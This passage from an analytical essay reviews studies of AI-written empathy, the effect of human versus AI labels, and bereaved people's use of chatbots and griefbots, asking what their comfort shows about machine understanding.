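The AI's clearest advantage was therefore in seeming to share feelings and to care, the two things there is least reason to think it does. The clinicians could judge only how the answers read.

Two meta-analyses, which pool results from several studies, come from medicine. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* combines four studies, in which replies written with AI were on average about one standard deviation more empathic than physicians' own. The margin of error runs from 0.44 to 1.60, and the studies differed a good deal. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* covers only written replies, and some of the people rating them were medical students or stand-ins for patients. Neither meta-analysis is about bereavement. A patient asking about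 a rash mostly wants to know what it is, while the widower may want only kindness.

### The same words from a person

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people shared emotional experiences of their own and received replies written by AI. To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers kept the wording the same but told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those who believed this rated the reply as more empathic and supportive. ScienceBlog's *People Prefer Human Empathy Over AI, Even When Identical* reports that they also felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones, and that the effect held for different AI models and longer conversations.

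Most of the difference between the labels disappeared when the AI's reply only recognised what the person was feeling, without expressing shared feeling or care. When people could choose between an immediate AI reply and a human one that would take days or weeks, many chose to wait for the human, some even when that person would only confirm having read their story. Those who chose AI mentioned speed, convenience or wanting to avoid another person's judgement.

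A separate study of medical questions, *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, varied both who wrote the answers and who readers were told had written them. The chatbot's answers averaged 3.25 for empathy and the physicians' 2.60. Readers also rated answers higher when they believed a physician had written them, by the same amount whoever the real author was. The highest ratings therefore went to answers that a chatbot had written and readers credited to a physician. In Rubin's experiments, too, people gave the highest empathy ratings when they credited a response to a human who had not written it.

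In everyday life, people usually know whether they are talking to a machine, and can choose. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, gave participants that choice in four studies and always told them truthfully who had written the reply. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in 20 unhappy situations. In one, they went to tell their father how much they cared about him and found that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they picked a reply from a pile marked "human" or a pile marked "AI", then rated it. In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives and later received replies to up to two of them.

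| Study | Participants | Chose a human | AI's lead, on a seven-point scale | Who wrote the human replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 57% of the time | 0.89 | Undergraduate research assistants |
| 2 | 196 | 58% | 0.84 | Undergraduate research assistants |
| 3 | 195 | 62% | 0.21 | Crisis responders, and other writers picked for their empathy |
| 4 | 148 | 58% | 0.26 | Strangers answering the participant's own story |

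The first row shows the AI's lead in overall quality, and the other rows show its lead in how heard people felt. The lead is much smaller in the last two studies, where the human writers were either better at the task or answering a real person. Because of this, and because none of the studies included good friends, it is risky to assume that a chatbot would also do better than a good friend.

Wenger and colleagues call this pattern a paradox, because people avoid the source whose replies they rate more highly. It is less puzzling if people use different criteria for choosing a source and rating its replies. Someone may want a letter from her brother while knowing that a stranger could write her a better one. The ratings also have a weakness, since participants rated AI's replies only when they had picked AI. If they picked AI when they wanted calm, orderly words and a human when they wanted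 company, they were rating replies to different needs.

The second study gives some support to Perry's argument that empathy is valuable partly because it demands something of the giver. Each extra point of perceived effort went with a rise of 1.09 points in feeling heard for human replies, but only 0.72 for AI replies. Yet participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans had, so people can evidently feel that someone has made an effort when no one has. Wenger and colleagues suggest that some participants may have answered as if the AI were a person.

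Of these experiments, the one involving the father's imagined death comes closest to bereavement. Yin, Rubin and Wenger's fourth study let people write about their own lives, so some may have written about a death, but none of the three was designed to recruit bereaved people.

### Mourners and regular users

Four studies address grief more directly. *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who regularly used ChatGPT for emotional support, some of them after a loss. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) had bereaved people talk to simulations of someone they had lost. *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) interviewed people already using griefbots, and *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked members of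 the public what they thought of griefbots.

| | Who took part | How researchers found them | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 270 users in 29 countries | An online survey panel, in April 2024 | People who tried ChatGPT once or twice and stopped |
| Manning and colleagues | 16 bereaved adults aged 22 to 50 | Social media and word of mouth | People unwilling to talk to a simulation; anyone mourning a partner or child |
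| Li and Lan | 26 griefbot users in China aged 17 to 40 | Social media where people discuss digital mourning | People who gave up within a month |
| Lu and colleagues | 25 adults in Guangdong, 23 of them bereaved | Personal contacts, chosen for variety | People without a degree |

A 20-year-old man in Luo's survey, whose father had died, wrote that ChatGPT responded "more like a human who genuinely cared about the loss of my father". This led him to open up more, because he didn't feel he was being a burden. He added that it didn't feel as though a real human was behind the messages.

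He felt cared for without believing that anyone cared, which suggests that a mourner can be comforted without being fooled. A friend who shared his sorrow would have had her own to deal with, and he might have held back to spare her. If ChatGPT has no feelings, that lack was part of what made it easy to talk to. But he didn't quote what it wrote, so we can't tell from his answer how well it understood what he had lost.

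Others found the same system cold. A 29-year-old woman wrote that, despite its supportive words, she felt "it couldn't understand how I really feel". Several people disliked being told to see a doctor or therapist, and one called such a reply "official". Luo and colleagues think these users ran into safety rules and took them as coldness. A mourner who mentions wanting to be with his dead wife could get the same reply whether he is suicidal or only misses her.

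Luo and colleagues surveyed 270 people who had used ChatGPT for emotional support, and only one found it no help at all. But they excluded anyone who had used it this way only once or twice, so the survey would have missed a woman who wrote to ChatGPT on the night of a funeral, got a list of helplines and never went back. The respondents had also sought support for many reasons, including panic attacks, break-ups and poor marks, and few of the published answers mention a death.

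Comfort from a chatbot also depends on what other support is available. When one of Li and Lan's interviewees told a friend how she felt about her grandfather's death, the friend answered that what's done is done and she had to move forward. Reddit users give similar reasons for turning to AI with personal troubles of all kinds. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) lists constant availability, anonymity, the absence of judgement, and not feeling like a burden. None of these requires the AI to understand anything, and a diary offers most of them.

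These people valued getting answers, which a diary can't give. But telling someone may help no matter who is listening. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an experiment in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited equally whether they believed they were talking to a person or to AI. If part of the comfort comes from the telling, that part can't be evidence of how well the listener understood.

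### Comfort from an inaccurate imitation

Someone who talks to a griefbot wants to feel understood by the dead person. The system therefore has to model both the person who died and the person who is grieving accurately, and it may do well with one but not the other.

The participants in Manning's study described a dead relative or friend in a short questionnaire. Ten of the sixteen chose a grandparent. Two of the deaths had happened within the past year and three at least twenty years earlier. An operator gave the description to GPT-4, then passed messages between the participant and the model, checking and lightly editing the replies. Each participant talked for about twenty minutes with a version that spoke as the dead person and about twenty with a version that spoke about them, in random order.

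Most preferred the first version, and some were deeply moved. One woman said she was getting closure she had badly needed. Another remembered that her grandmother had promised to visit her after death, and thanked the simulation for keeping the promise. Many participants also spoke to the second version as though it were the dead person, calling it "grandma" or "grandpa" even after it had introduced itself as someone else.

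Participants forgave some factual mistakes. Jed Brubaker, one of the researchers, says in CU Boulder's *If you could chat with an AI ghost* that a chatbot might not know exactly when a grandmother was born, but that a piece of slang she had used made a great impression. But one simulation that got a stepfather's background right called the participant "champ", which the stepfather would never have said. The participant nearly ended the session, and told the researchers that once it sounded wrong he couldn't get back into it.

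Manning and colleagues conclude that participants cared more about feeling than about fact, but the examples suggest that participants were strict about accuracy in the things that had made up the relationship and relaxed about the rest. What a man called his stepson is also a fact, and the stepson is a better source for it than any official record. A granddaughter may never have known her grandmother's exact date of birth, but she heard her say "mija" hundreds of times. Knowing which mistakes matter to a particular mourner is part of grasping the significance of a loss, and the model had no information showing that "champ" was one of them.

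The comfort is therefore limited evidence about the model. Given a few sentences of description, GPT-4 could speak in a way that relatives found familiar, which takes some general knowledge of how affectionate grandparents talk. One participant was struck when the simulation asked whether she was taking care of her own heart and not just everyone else's, and wondered where the question had come from. It may have come from something she had written about the dead man or herself, but it would also suit many people who spend their time looking after others.

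An AI version of a dead person could even resemble them by accident. One woman tried a version that spoke as her grandmother and another that spoke about her. She found the second more like her grandmother, who had talked at people rather than with them, as the narrator did. The researchers hadn't known this about her grandmother. The woman recognised her grandmother in the narrator, but this didn't comfort her.

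The comfort people report shows more about the mourners than about the AI. They gave the system its material, overlooked what didn't fit and supplied the history that made its words meaningful to them. They also wanted to talk to the person who had died more than to hear about them. The widow Bowlby describes, who knows that her husband is dead and still listens for his footsteps, would probably have behaved the same way. One participant said she didn't see the chatbot as a person but still called it "you", because she was thinking of what she would ask the person who had died.

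All sixteen said they would use such a system again, but almost all feared what it would do to others in their families. One woman worried about her brother, who months after the death was still asking how the dead woman could have done this to him. She thought no answer would ever be enough for him and that he might become addicted to asking. People in his position are the most likely to be harmed, and a study that depends on volunteers who feel ready for a twenty-minute conversation is unlikely to include them.

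### When users correct the dead

Twenty minutes is too short to show what happens when someone keeps using a griefbot. Li and Lan's interviewees had used theirs for one month to two years, mostly by setting up a general chatbot such as Doubao to play the dead person. They chose what to tell the bot. One woman gave it warm memories of her grandmother, the grandmother's illnesses and some of her regrets, but left out what she considered family shame. When the bot said something out of character, users corrected it. "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way," one wrote. Another user didn't correct his simulated uncle's memory lapses because he thought it was normal for a man of that age to forget things.

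A user's corrections can make a simulation more accurate only if they reflect what the person was really like. The woman who corrected the simulation of her father admitted that she was gradually forgetting how stubborn and stern he had been, because she didn't want him to become like that. A bot that learns from her will be gentler than he was, and may feel more like him to her as her memory of him softens. She could then feel increasingly understood by her father while the simulation moved further from how he would have understood her.

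Another user showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The bot replied that it had been very windy that day, and that when her grandmother told her to wear a scarf, the user had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The user couldn't remember this and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the bot had made it up.

The reply shows how far explanatory understanding can go without knowledge of a particular life. A grandmother fussing over a scarf is believable, and the child's answer would please a grieving granddaughter. But the model had no evidence that this happened that afternoon, unless the photograph showed the scarf. A friend who knew what memories mean to a mourner would hesitate to invent one. The interviews can't show how often this happens or whether such memories last, because Li and Lan relied on what users recalled and had no record of what users had remembered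 before.

Some people used a simulation knowing that it wasn't real. One woman felt guilty for having once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. Calling a simulation of her grandmother made her feel forgiven, though she told Li and Lan that she knew it wasn't real. Only her grandmother could have forgiven her, and nobody can say whether she would have. The woman's relief from guilt is worth having, but it isn't evidence that anyone understood her.

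Lu's interviewees, who were commenting on griefbots rather than describing their own use of one, expected errors to matter more. One said that if the AI differed greatly from his memories, he might find it ridiculous because he would realise it wasn't truly the person. Li and Lan's users also felt this at times, and an illogical answer broke the illusion for some of them, but they had kept using the bot for at least a month. People who find the errors unbearable presumably stop sooner, so the difference between the two groups may be due more to who was left to interview than to how people react to errors.

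### A listener who has also lost someone

Bereavement support groups, such as the self-help group of bereaved parents that Dennis Klass studied, bring together people with similar losses, partly in the belief that they will understand one another. The existence of Klass's group shows that some bereaved people want listeners like themselves, but not why, since a group also offers company, practical advice and a place where nobody minds hearing about the dead.

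One reason may be an effect that Hodges found in new mothers. They felt better understood by women with similar experience, even though those women did not understand them any more accurately.

The experiments comparing AI with people can't test whether the same is true of grief, because their human replies came from undergraduates, crisis responders and strangers online, none of whom were chosen for having lost someone. A test could use Rubin's method to give widowed people the same message, labelled as written by a widow, a married woman or an AI system. If recipients valued the message most when it was labelled as a widow's, they would be responding to shared loss and not only to the author being human.

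A fourth version could have the AI truthfully pass on what widowed people have said, for example that many of them found the second year harder than they had expected. This would give the widower some of what a support group offers without the AI pretending to have been bereaved. It might comfort him less than hearing it from a widow in person, and the experiment would measure any difference.

### Is the label effect a mistake?

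On one view, people who value a reply less because AI wrote it are prejudiced, since the words, and any understanding they express, are the same whoever wrote them. Wenger and colleagues say their participants' preference for humans may be part of a wider aversion to algorithms, which also appears when people ask for advice on dating or moral dilemmas. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, an AI label made medical advice seem less empathic and less reliable, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A wish for care can't explain the drop in perceived reliability, because advice doesn't become less reliable when its author feels nothing.

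On the other view, the recipients are right, because being understood includes another person's care and effort. Yin and colleagues define feeling heard as perceiving that one is understood, validated and valued. Perry's argument implies that if nobody is behind the reply to value the recipients, they have good reason to feel less heard when they learn this.

Rubin's results fit this second view better than they fit a general prejudice against AI, because the label mattered much less when a reply only recognised people's feelings, which AI can do. It would also be odd to say that people failed to appreciate good writing when they waited just to know that a person had read their story.

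Each view is right about a different question. The widower can check against his own feelings whether a reply has correctly identified what he dreads about selling the house, so he is being unfair to the machine if the label changes his answer. But the label should change whether he thinks someone is sorry for him. Most of the rating scales combine these questions by asking how empathic or supportive a reply is. Researchers could ask recipients separately whether the reply got their feelings right and whether they think anyone cares about them, then see which answer changes with the label.

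Even on the second view, the comfort has some value. The young man whose father had died knew he was writing to ChatGPT and was glad of it. But the label effect also applies to letters that people write themselves. Rubin's participants valued a supposedly human reply less if they suspected its author had used AI. A widower who receives a beautifully worded letter from his niece may now wonder whether she wrote it.
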